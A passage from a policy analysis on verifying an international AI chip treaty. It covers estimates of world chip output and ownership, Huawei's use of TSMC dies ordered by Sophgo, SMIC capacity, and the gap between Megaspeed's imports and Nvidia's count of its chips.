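UNSCOM's comparison was much easier because it covered one country and one product. Inspectors could trace the growth medium from import to storage site and ask what hospitals had done with the rest. The gap was 44% of imports, far too large to be explained by a misplaced decimal point or a late shipment. Inspectors also had the right to examine sites in person. Between October 1994 and March 1995, they carried out 13 biological inspections, and monitoring teams made another 51 visits to 20 sites.

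The OPCW usually follows up a discrepancy by letter. It made 200 industry inspections in 2024, at about 4% of the plants open to inspection, but it chose them mainly to check what the plants produce. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any location, but no member had done so by the end of 2024.

A legal right of access does not guarantee cooperation, as Syria shows. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and a Security Council resolution obliged it to give the OPCW immediate and unfettered access. But Syria held up full consultations on its weapons declaration from April 2021 to October 2023, mainly by refusing a visa to the OPCW's lead technical expert. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, and 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open. Iraq made its first admission when it badly wanted the oil embargo lifted,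 so the embargo may have mattered as much as the right to inspect.

A chip treaty could avoid many of the discrepancies the OPCW encounters by matching individual shipments instead of annual totals. The exporting and importing governments would each report the chip models and quantities under a shared shipment number. A cargo at sea on 31 December would then appear as one open shipment instead of two discrepancies, and a customs officer's choice of tariff code would not affect the count. The treaty would also need binding definitions of export and transit, because the OPCW's were voluntary and each state could keep its own.

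Even perfect matching of declarations would miss a shipment that neither side declared, or one to a country outside the treaty. In 2023, seven members of the Chemical Weapons Convention exported Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members, which have no duty to declare what they received. For those shipments, the OPCW has only the exporter's figure. If a country outside a chip treaty bought chips and secretly resold them to a member, the vendor's records would show the first sale but not where the chips ended up.

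## World output of AI chips: how many were made and how many can be traced to owners

No treaty obliges states to report their trade in AI chips, so there is no chip equivalent of the OPCW's tables. But most AI chip designers are publicly listed and must publish accounts, which Epoch AI uses to estimate world output. It estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year. Its work is a good test of how accurately outsiders can estimate world output without seeing the companies' order books.

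### From revenue to units

For Nvidia, the largest vendor, the calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with the revenue that the company reports each quarter for data-centre "compute", which leaves out networking equipment. The researchers estimate each model's share of it from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then calculate:

*chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share of revenue ÷ average price*

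In the quarter that ended in April 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, a weakened chip designed for China. This was about 13% of compute revenue, which puts the total at about $35.4 billion. Nearly 70% came from Blackwell, the newest generation at the time. That leaves about 17% for the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. With Epoch AI's price ranges, and ignoring the few per cent of revenue from software and services, the quarter works out as follows:

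| Chips | Revenue | Price per chip | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.8 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 665,000 | 590,000–750,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $6.0 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 235,000 | 200,000–275,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 405,000 | 355,000–460,000 |
| Total | $35.4 billion | | 1,305,000 | 1,145,000–1,485,000 |

The range in the last row is too wide because it assumes that all three prices are at the same end of their ranges, but also too narrow because it treats the revenue shares as exact. Epoch AI deals with both problems by running a simulation that picks a random value for each uncertain price and share, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. In most of the intervals Epoch AI publishes, the upper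 end is about twice the lower end.

### The best and worst known vendors

Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its compute revenue separately and has disclosed some totals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its combined total is only 2% below Huang's because its overestimate of Hopper cancels most of its 15% underestimate of Blackwell.

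The Hopper figure is also a weaker test of the method than it seems, because Epoch AI partly fitted its estimate to the number Nvidia had disclosed. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made some of its prices too high. The fix pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's number, so it raised its price assumptions again. It had good reason to do this, but the 15% error for Blackwell is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

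AMD's AI chip output is harder to estimate because the company reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI had to assume that AI chips made up 40–53% of AMD's $4.34 billion in data-centre revenue.

Google's chips are even harder to count. It has bought TPUs for its own data centres instead of selling them, so there is no sales revenue to start from. The researchers start instead from its supplier, Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom chips, and perhaps 90% of those were for Google, so Google's share was about $12 billion. To convert this into a number of chips, they estimate the price of a TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to make, Google pays $10,000 for it at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65%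 margin. Both margins are within Epoch AI's range, and the lower one implies 43% more chips for the same money. The estimates also depend on the mix of models. In January 2026, new assumptions about when Google moved from one model to the next raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing capacity by 36%.

Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon, which designs a chip called Trainium. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on satellite images of two large data centres, Amazon's statements about them and guesses about what share of the chips they held. The next month Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. A treaty body that had relied on the first figure would have wrongly concluded that 1.1 million chips were missing.

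The world total also leaves some chips out. Epoch AI doesn't track AI chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel or start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these chips together are probably less than 10% of world capacity. Its figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most others, so they don't fully solve the opening inventory problem. They also include chips that owners have since scrapped.

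The total is already out of date. The computing capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth rate held through 2026, vendors would sell at least 25 million H100e that year, bringing the cumulative total to about 45 million.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

A treaty body could also check whether the world produced enough wafers, packaging and memory to make the chips vendors sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components does this for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

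The researchers start with the estimated sales of each chip and add the chips that the designer had made but not sold, which can be numerous and do not appear in sales revenue. When the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. At the H20's production cost, that is 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports.

Next comes the manufacturing lag. Packaging starts about eight weeks before a sale, and a quarter has 13 weeks, so the model assigns two thirds of the packaging to the previous quarter. If a company sold 300,000 chips between April and June, it would have used packaging capacity for 200,000 of them between January and March. The last step converts chips into components. For packaging, the formula is:

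*packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that survive)*

The formulas for logic wafers and memory are similar. They also allow for the dies and memory that the packaging firm throws away when a package fails.

Supply has to be estimated from other evidence. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but analysts put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it totaled about 645,000 wafers for 2025. The researchers estimate memory supply from Micron's figure for the size of the HBM market and logic wafer supply from TSMC's revenue.

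| Component | World supply in 2025 | Used by the four designers | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | About 3.8 million | 10% | About 3.4 million |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | About 645,000 | 87% | About 84,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion | 90% | $3.5 billion |

The chips fit within the world's supply of packaging and memory, with 10–13% to spare. In the simulation, the chance that the four designers used more than the world produced is about zero for packaging and 5% for memory. The sales estimates for 2025 are therefore unlikely to be much too high.

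They could still be too low. If each packaging wafer yielded 15 large chips (an assumed figure), the 84,000 leftover wafers would be enough for about 1.3 million chips. The leftover memory, at $15 a gigabyte, would be enough for about 800,000 B300s. Other designers certainly used some of these wafers and memory, and TSMC may have left some packaging capacity idle, but what remains would easily be enough for a secret order of 200,000 chips.

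The comparison is also not fully independent, because the chip numbers on the demand side come from the same sales estimates. If Nvidia had sold 100,000 chips off the books, the calculation would leave out their components, and the only sign would be a slightly larger remainder.

Logic wafer production is almost no help in estimating how many AI chips were made. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI chip designers combined. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 are 4–13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, depending on the quarter. That disagreement is about as large as AI's share of advanced wafers. Packaging and memory production are much more useful, because AI chips use most of the supply.

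Other analysts' figures give some idea of the margin of error. For AMD's packaging in 2025, the bank JP Morgan estimated 52,000 wafers and Epoch AI 55,000. For Google's, JP Morgan estimated 96,000 and Epoch AI 81,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include Broadcom's other customers. The market researcher TrendForce's estimates of the four designers' shares of HBM total 95% instead of 90%, which would halve the leftover memory. The results also depend on assumptions about timing. In a version of the calculation that assumed a lag of 16 weeks for logic wafers instead of 10, Epoch AI put the four designers' share of packaging at more than 90%.

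Quarterly estimates are less reliable than annual ones. The estimated share of packaging fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 83% in the second. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the component data advises readers to trust the annual figure when a quarter looks odd.

A large enough gap in one quarter can still be informative. In the last three months of 2024, the four designers accounted for only 64% of the world's HBM, leaving about $2.65 billion worth unexplained. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million stacks of HBM to them in December. If these were 16-gigabyte stacks priced at $12–15 a gigabyte, they were worth $1.3–1.7 billion, or at least half of the gap. In the next quarter, the unexplained share fell from 36% to 15%.

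### From buyers to owners

Vendors sell many of their chips to server makers, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership has to infer the final owners from several kinds of evidence.

Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts' estimates for 2024 imply that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of data-centre revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. Epoch AI put Meta's share higher for 2025, at about 13%, because Meta's capital spending had grown so quickly.

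These companies also get a discount, so their share of the chips is slightly larger than their share of the revenue. Suppose they buy half of all chips and pay 10% less than everyone else. The average price is then 95% of the full price and theirs is 90%, so they get about 6% more chips per dollar than average.

The discount is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it had met its plan.

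The evidence is much better for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. It reported having 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. In 2025 it published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted the added megawatts into chips, assuming about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 and 2.3 for each B300, including the chip's share of server power, and estimated a total of about 497,000 GPUs. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

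According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Google owned the most, about 5 million H100 equivalents.

A treaty declaration would need to list where the chips are, and ownership is a poor guide to that because American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not estimate the chips' locations. In a newer dataset based on customs records and domestic production figures, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. About 10% is in China, including chips that China made itself, which leaves 18% for the rest of the world.

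Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were operating at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes one quarter. If states had declared only working chips on that date, their declarations would have fallen about 4 million H100e short of the sales figures even if they had hidden nothing. A treaty should therefore require states to declare chips in warehouses and in transit as well.

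### The untraced remainder

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many AI chips could be in hidden data centres. Of 20.2 million chips, they count 15.7 million as traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners that the data doesn't name individually, and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect researchers could trace much of this too, "leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for", and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

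The paper calls these units chips, but they are H100e, the unit Epoch AI uses for both its world total of about 20 million and its ownership shares. The five largest owners hold 71% of 20.2 million H100e, or 14.3 million. Adding 550,000 for Elon Musk's AI company xAI and 852,000 for CoreWeave gives 15.7 million, the same as the paper's figure for traced chips. The difference matters to an inspector because a million H100e could be a million H100s, about 400,000 Blackwells or 1.5 million Trainium2s.

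The figure of a million is also a judgement, not the result of tracing particular owners. Some of the 3.36 million is easy to assign. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e. CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of their chips, those 15 together have at most 852,000 H100e. Even if researchers traced all of these, about 2.4 million would remain. To reach a million, they would have to find another 1.4 million in smaller or Asian cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and laboratories. That may be possible, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't attempt it.

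Small errors in the other figures can change the untraced remainder a lot. If the five largest owners had 68% of world capacity instead of 71%, another 600,000 H100e would be untraced. The remainder probably also includes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to as much as 1.6 million H100e.

A limit of a million H100e on the largest hidden cluster is too high in one respect, because the untraced chips belong to many owners and are unlikely to have all been gathered in one place. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a site that size would draw about a gigawatt, a hundred times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. Many small sites are a more realistic worry. A million H100e would fill 200 of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart describe.

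But the limit could also be too low, because a chip with a known owner can still be in a secret place. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has identified data centres holding only 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100e. If a government asked a cloud company to install 200,000 of its chips at a secret site, the ownership data would still count them as traced. The data would also count the 1.12 million that Chinese owners hold as traced, even if they were at secret sites. The total also excludes designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, which could have produced up to about 2 million H100e.

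### What company records would add

Companies have records of most of the numbers Epoch AI has to estimate. Nvidia's invoices would replace the guesses about prices and revenue shares. A treaty body could use records from TSMC and the memory makers to find out who used the remaining 13% of packaging and 10% of memory.

This would make the figures much more accurate. A 15% error, like the one for Blackwell, would amount to nearly 4 million H100e on this year's expected sales. If the foundry and the vendor each count finished chips, their totals should differ only by stock, breakages and chips in transit. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, already publishes such figures. It produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, so its stock should have grown by 10,237, and an inspector could count the stock to check.

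Vendors' records are less conclusive about who ends up with the chips. Nvidia's annual report describes its figures for indirect customers as "an estimation" based on purchase orders, internal sales data and other sources. A treaty body would also need delivery records from server makers and distributors to trace chips to their owners, and data centres' equipment registers to locate the chips. TSMC's files record the customer that placed each order, but that customer may have lied about who the chips were for.

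## Huawei: chips a foundry made for a front company, and chips made at home

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made millions of dies for Sophgo, a little-known Chinese chip designer. The dies ended up in AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that the United States had barred from buying advanced chips since 2020. Huawei also gets dies from SMIC, China's leading foundry, whose records foreign governments can't inspect. Huawei uses dies from both foundries in its Ascend product line, so an error in estimating one supply leads to an error in estimating the other.

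### The Sophgo orders

Earlier reports had named SMIC as the maker of the Ascend 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. But in October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took a 910B apart and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then informed the American and Taiwanese governments, as Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reported. The die reportedly matched one that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reported that Sophgo denied ever having done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

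The House Select Committee on China (2026) reports that Sophgo bought roughly $500 million of wafers as if they were for its own products. It adds that TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty and has dropped other customers over similar concerns.

Estimates of the number of dies differ by almost half. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, in which government officials put the number at more than 2 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for SemiAnalysis, gives more than 2.9 million. At an assumed price of $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. About 80 dies of this size fit on each wafer, for a total of 4 million. The officials' figure would be right if half of those dies worked, and the SemiAnalysis figure would be right if 72%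 did. TSMC's wafer tests should settle the question, but the results aren't public.

TSMC's records correctly showed how many wafers it had made and which design was on them, but not who would use the dies. That mistake defeated the export controls, but it would have caused less error in a balance for a whole state. Sophgo and Huawei are both Chinese, so the dies would have counted as Chinese imports under either name, provided the treaty covered loose dies and someone had recognised these as AI dies. If the front company had been in Singapore, the dies would have been wrongly counted as Singapore's imports instead of China's.

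A treaty body could also have asked Sophgo what became of its purchases. Sophgo would have needed to either show that it still had the dies or identify the customers who bought them. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's next model, contains two of these dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for up to 1.45 million processors.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The United States responded with the foundry due diligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries had largely relied on what customers told them about a chip's performance. The rule requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that any logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre or finer technology is a restricted AI chip that needs a licence to be exported anywhere.

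CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that a vetted designer or packaging firm can overcome the presumption by attesting to the chip's performance, and so can the foundry if it does the packaging itself. The test includes a limit of 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the export date and whether the package contains HBM. Foundries must also complete a vetting form for each design customer and report regularly to the Bureau.

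The rule's legal basis became uncertain four months later, in May 2025, when the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the separate regulation that contained the worldwide licence requirement. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in July 2026 that this had reopened the gap Huawei had used. She noted in her letter that the Bureau issued guidance on 31 May and 17 June without addressing foundries, although the file name of the June document originally contained the rule's initials. The Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China also asked for clarification, but wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

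The original rule let a designer qualify temporarily through its foundry's vetting, but from April 2026 the designer would have had to apply directly to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December. In November, the Bureau formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the same regulation that narrowed the ways around the presumption.

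The vetting forms and quarterly reports are close to what a treaty body would want from TSMC. But for eighteen months, American legislators could not find out whether the licence requirement behind them was in force. A treaty should therefore require these reports directly, so that they don't depend on one country's export regulations.

### Estimating SMIC's output

The American rule does nothing to reveal what SMIC makes for Huawei. An outsider has to estimate it:

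*chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × share of packages that survive ÷ dies per chip*

The number of dies per wafer depends on their size. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is:

*dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI lists each die in the 910C at about 665 square millimetres and each of the two dies in the newer Ascend 950 at about 400. A 300-millimetre wafer therefore holds about 80 complete dies for the 910C or 143 for the Ascend 950.

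Yield also depends on size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If D is the number of defects per unit of area:

*yield = e^(−D × A)*

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows the defect density, D, but phone chips give some idea of it. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would. By the same formula, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's die and 35% for the 950's. A wafer would then have about 14 good dies of the older design or 50 of the newer, so an outsider who missed the change of design would misjudge the number of good dies per wafer by a factor of more than three.

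Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. In their scenarios, Ascend's share ranges from a few per cent to a third of the 2026 figure (20,000 wafers a month). Middle values of 52,000 wafers a month and a 13% share give Ascend about 81,000 wafers a year. With 143 dies per wafer and a 35% yield, SMIC would make 4.1 million good dies. Each Ascend 950 uses two dies, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages survive, so this would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. The table varies one factor at a time, with the others at their middle values. Its yield range corresponds to phone-chip yields of 60% to 80%.

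| Factor | Range | Ascend 950s a year |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 45,000–60,000 | 1.4–1.9 million |
| Share used for Ascend | 5–33% | 0.6–4.1 million |
| Die yield | 23–52% | 1.1–2.4 million |

The share of wafers causes most of the error. The total would be about 350,000 if all three factors were at the low end, and about 7 million if all three were at the high end.

SMIC's total capacity is the figure outsiders know best, partly because foreign companies sold SMIC many of its machines. The share of that capacity used for Huawei's AI chips is an internal decision that can change within months. Huawei's phone chips and the AI chips of its competitor Cambricon need the same supply of wafers. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour.

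The calculation also leaves out the fabs Huawei is building for itself. Patel and colleagues mention reports that these fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

The delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip adds another error while production is growing quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan's estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months at TSMC. Chips finished in December would then come from wafers started in April, when capacity was lower.

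### The limit set by memory

Good dies are useless for AI until someone packages them with memory, so the supply of HBM sets a second limit:

*chips = memory stacks × share of packages that survive ÷ stacks per chip*

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million foreign memory stacks, mostly from Samsung. Each 910C needs eight, so these would supply 1.6 million chips if every package worked and 1.3 million if 80% did. They calculate that Huawei could obtain enough logic dies for 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 but would finish only 805,000 for lack of memory.

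For 2026, they expected foreign memory to run out. CXMT, China's main memory maker, would supply about 2 million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, made a year later, is 1.5 million Ascends, five times the top of that range.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
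| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the total avoids the HBM limit because the 950PR probably uses something like LPDDR, a slower but much more plentiful kind of memory. Patel and colleagues had considered this option but thought such memory was unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for prefill, the stage at which a model reads its prompt, which depends less on fast memory.

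Epoch AI calls its estimate of the amount of smuggled HBM highly speculative. It took two distributors' revenue above the usual level, assumed that all of the excess came from smuggled HBM, and divided it by $15 a gigabyte.

Estimates for Chinese HBM depend heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end levels and adds five months for production. Those assumptions cut its estimate of 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

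### How far published estimates differ

Epoch AI collected estimates of Huawei's output from other analysts, news organisations and the US Commerce Department, and used them to choose its own.

| Estimate from | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 |
| 36kr, a Chinese news outlet | 400,000 (910B only) | – |
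| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | – |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000 |

The highest figure for 2025 is four times the lowest. Part of that gap may come from differences in which chips were counted, since Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have included only those made entirely in China. Bloomberg's figure covers one model, but it is less than half of the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected.

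Patel and colleagues' total for 2025 is 15% above Bernstein's when counted in chips, but 39% above it when counted in dies, at about 1.46 million against 1.05 million. The gap is larger in dies because Patel and colleagues' total includes many more 910Cs, which have two dies each.

These totals don't show how many dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues' figures for the two years imply that Huawei's finished chips contained about 2 million dies, and that Huawei needed about 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. At that failure rate, Huawei could have built all those Ascends without SMIC if TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies, but SMIC must have made at least half a million if TSMC had supplied 2 million. A teardown of a single chip can identify the foundry, but a treaty body would need a large random sample to estimate each foundry's share.

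### Whether intelligence agencies could do better

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about governments' ability to count chips. In an online exchange about a deal between the United States and China to destroy AI chips, Greenblatt predicted that each country's intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other's stock to within 5% without much difficulty. The governments could help by showing each other what they have. Greenblatt also doesn't expect much deliberate concealment until late, so ordinary business records should still exist.

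One respondent called this plausible, or even likely, but doubted that anyone could be confident of it. The respondent noted that public estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, and doubted that American or Chinese intelligence would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust production records that American companies had created and shared. Counting errors matter more as a deal becomes more ambitious. If a deal is meant to leave a rival with 10% of its chips but the count misses 5% of the stock, the rival keeps about 15%, or about 50% more than intended.

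Governments, unlike the public analysts, can demand records. After the teardown, American officials could ask TSMC how many dies it had sold to Sophgo, and the answer should have been nearly exact. But they first needed a reason to ask, and as far as the public record shows, they had one because a private firm opened a processor. Sophgo's orders also count against the prediction that concealment will come late, because Huawei got its dies through a front company in 2023, when it had only export controls to evade.

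By the estimates in the previous section, about 10% of the world's 20 million H100e were in China at the end of 2025, so a 5% error in its stock would be only about 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's 2025 output alone is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, or about 85,000 either way. That is already most of the 5% margin, and estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips would add more uncertainty. Greenblatt's 5% therefore seems realistic for chips that pass through TSMC and a few listed American companies, if the other side accepts the records. Reaching 5% for chips made in China would probably require access to the fabs.

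### What inspectors would have to record at a fab

Most of the missing numbers already exist inside SMIC, because a foundry needs them to run its business. Inspectors would want these records for each design:

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Wafers started with each set of masks | The share of capacity used for AI chips |
| Test results for each wafer | The yield |
| Destruction of failed dies | That nobody has sold them as lower-grade chips |
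| Dies sent to each packaging firm, with its receipts | Losses or diversion on the way |
| Size and reference images of each large die | Which fab made a die found elsewhere |
| Dies and memory in storage | How many more chips the state could assemble |

Masks are the patterned plates that a fab uses to print a design. Each design needs its own set, so counting wafers by mask set would replace the 5–33% range with a measured figure. SMIC could falsify its log, so inspectors would also need their own instruments on the machines, as Baker proposed for the hypothetical chip treaty.

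Reference images would help inspectors detect chips ordered through front companies. TechInsights identified the maker of Huawei's die from the die alone. If inspectors kept an image of every large design, they could identify the makers of processors sampled from data centres in the same way. A die's size is also informative. Sophgo's dies were almost five times as large as Huawei's phone chip, and an inspector who saw millions of them could have asked what they were for.

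### Dies and memory in storage

These records would begin when inspectors arrived, but parts made earlier can be assembled into chips long afterwards. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, yet in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to last up to another nine months. A treaty that exempted everything fabricated before 2025 would have let Huawei keep assembling exempt chips into 2026. If the treaty had counted only finished chips, its opening inventory would have left out all the dies that had not yet been assembled.

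The stock would also be easy to hide. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so the 50,000 in the calculation above would fit in 2,000 carriers. The registers in the two draft treaties cover clusters of AI chips, so they wouldn't include a warehouse of wafers. Inspectors at declared packaging plants should notice old dies arriving, but a state could package them at an undeclared plant.

Announcing a cut-off date in advance makes this worse. The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues place Samsung's shipment of 7 million stacks between those dates. The stacks were enough for about 700,000 910Cs after packaging losses. Treaty negotiations would give states much longer than a month to prepare. The opening declaration should therefore include wafers, loose dies and memory, and suppliers' records should go back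 to well before the talks began.

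## Megaspeed: import records against a count of chips in data centres

Nvidia sent staff to count the chips held by its customer Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres. Journalists then compared the count with customs records, and it was about 50,000 chips lower than the number Megaspeed had imported. Outsiders can't do such a count for Huawei's chips because they can't enter the places that hold them.

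Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and most of its clients are Chinese. For most of the period, American rules let those clients rent advanced chips abroad but required a licence to ship the chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking any law. By early December 2026, nobody had proved that any of its chips had gone to China. Bloomberg, which made the comparison, found no clear evidence that any had, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025).

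### The available records

| Record | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imports, 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs | At least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion |
| Visits to data centres | Nvidia | Servers and racks equal to about 86,000 chips |
| Sales through hardware partners | Nvidia | 50,000 too low |
| Later checks of warehouses | Nvidia | No published number |
| Answers to reporters' questions | Data centre operators | Two of eight said they held no Megaspeed hardware |

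The import figure comes from customs entries compiled by the company Big Trade Data. A summary of Bloomberg's December 2025 investigation, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, adds that more than half of the chips were Blackwells, then Nvidia's newest generation.

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces one such entry. On 27 June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $25.4 million of servers with Nvidia H800 chips from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur. The entry lists a server model, a tariff code and a value, but not the number of chips. The shipment would have contained about 750 chips at Megaspeed's average of about $33,800 per imported chip, about 640 at $40,000, or about 850 at $30,000. Reporters who visited the importer's address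 found a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign, so the address did not show where the servers went.

The two newspapers' totals also differ by more than their dates can explain. The Times found more than 200 shipments worth nearly $2 billion between June 2024 and June 2025. According to Bloomberg's summary, Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system was due to start. That would be at least $2.3 billion of the $4.6 billion total, more in six weeks than the Times found in a year. The Times looked at one subsidiary in one country and used a different database, while Bloomberg also covered Indonesia. Anyone who relied on the Times' total would have thought that Megaspeed had far fewer chips to account for.

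### The gap

With the customs figure as the book inventory and Nvidia's site visits as the count, the balance is:

*136,000 imported − 86,000 counted = 50,000 unaccounted for*

The missing chips are 37% of the imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that 80% of them were Blackwells, and estimates that together they equal about 111,000 H100e and were originally worth about $1.7 billion. Epoch AI treats the diversion as an allegation, and its range for the number of chips diverted starts at zero.

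The total may hide a larger discrepancy. According to the summary of Bloomberg's investigation, inventory details that Nvidia gave to American officials showed only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If that means 5,000, and exactly half of the imports were Blackwells, the two generations compare as follows:

| | Imported | Counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 68,000 | 5,000 | 63,000 missing |
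| Older chips | 68,000 | 81,000 | 13,000 too many |
| Total | 136,000 | 86,000 | 50,000 missing |

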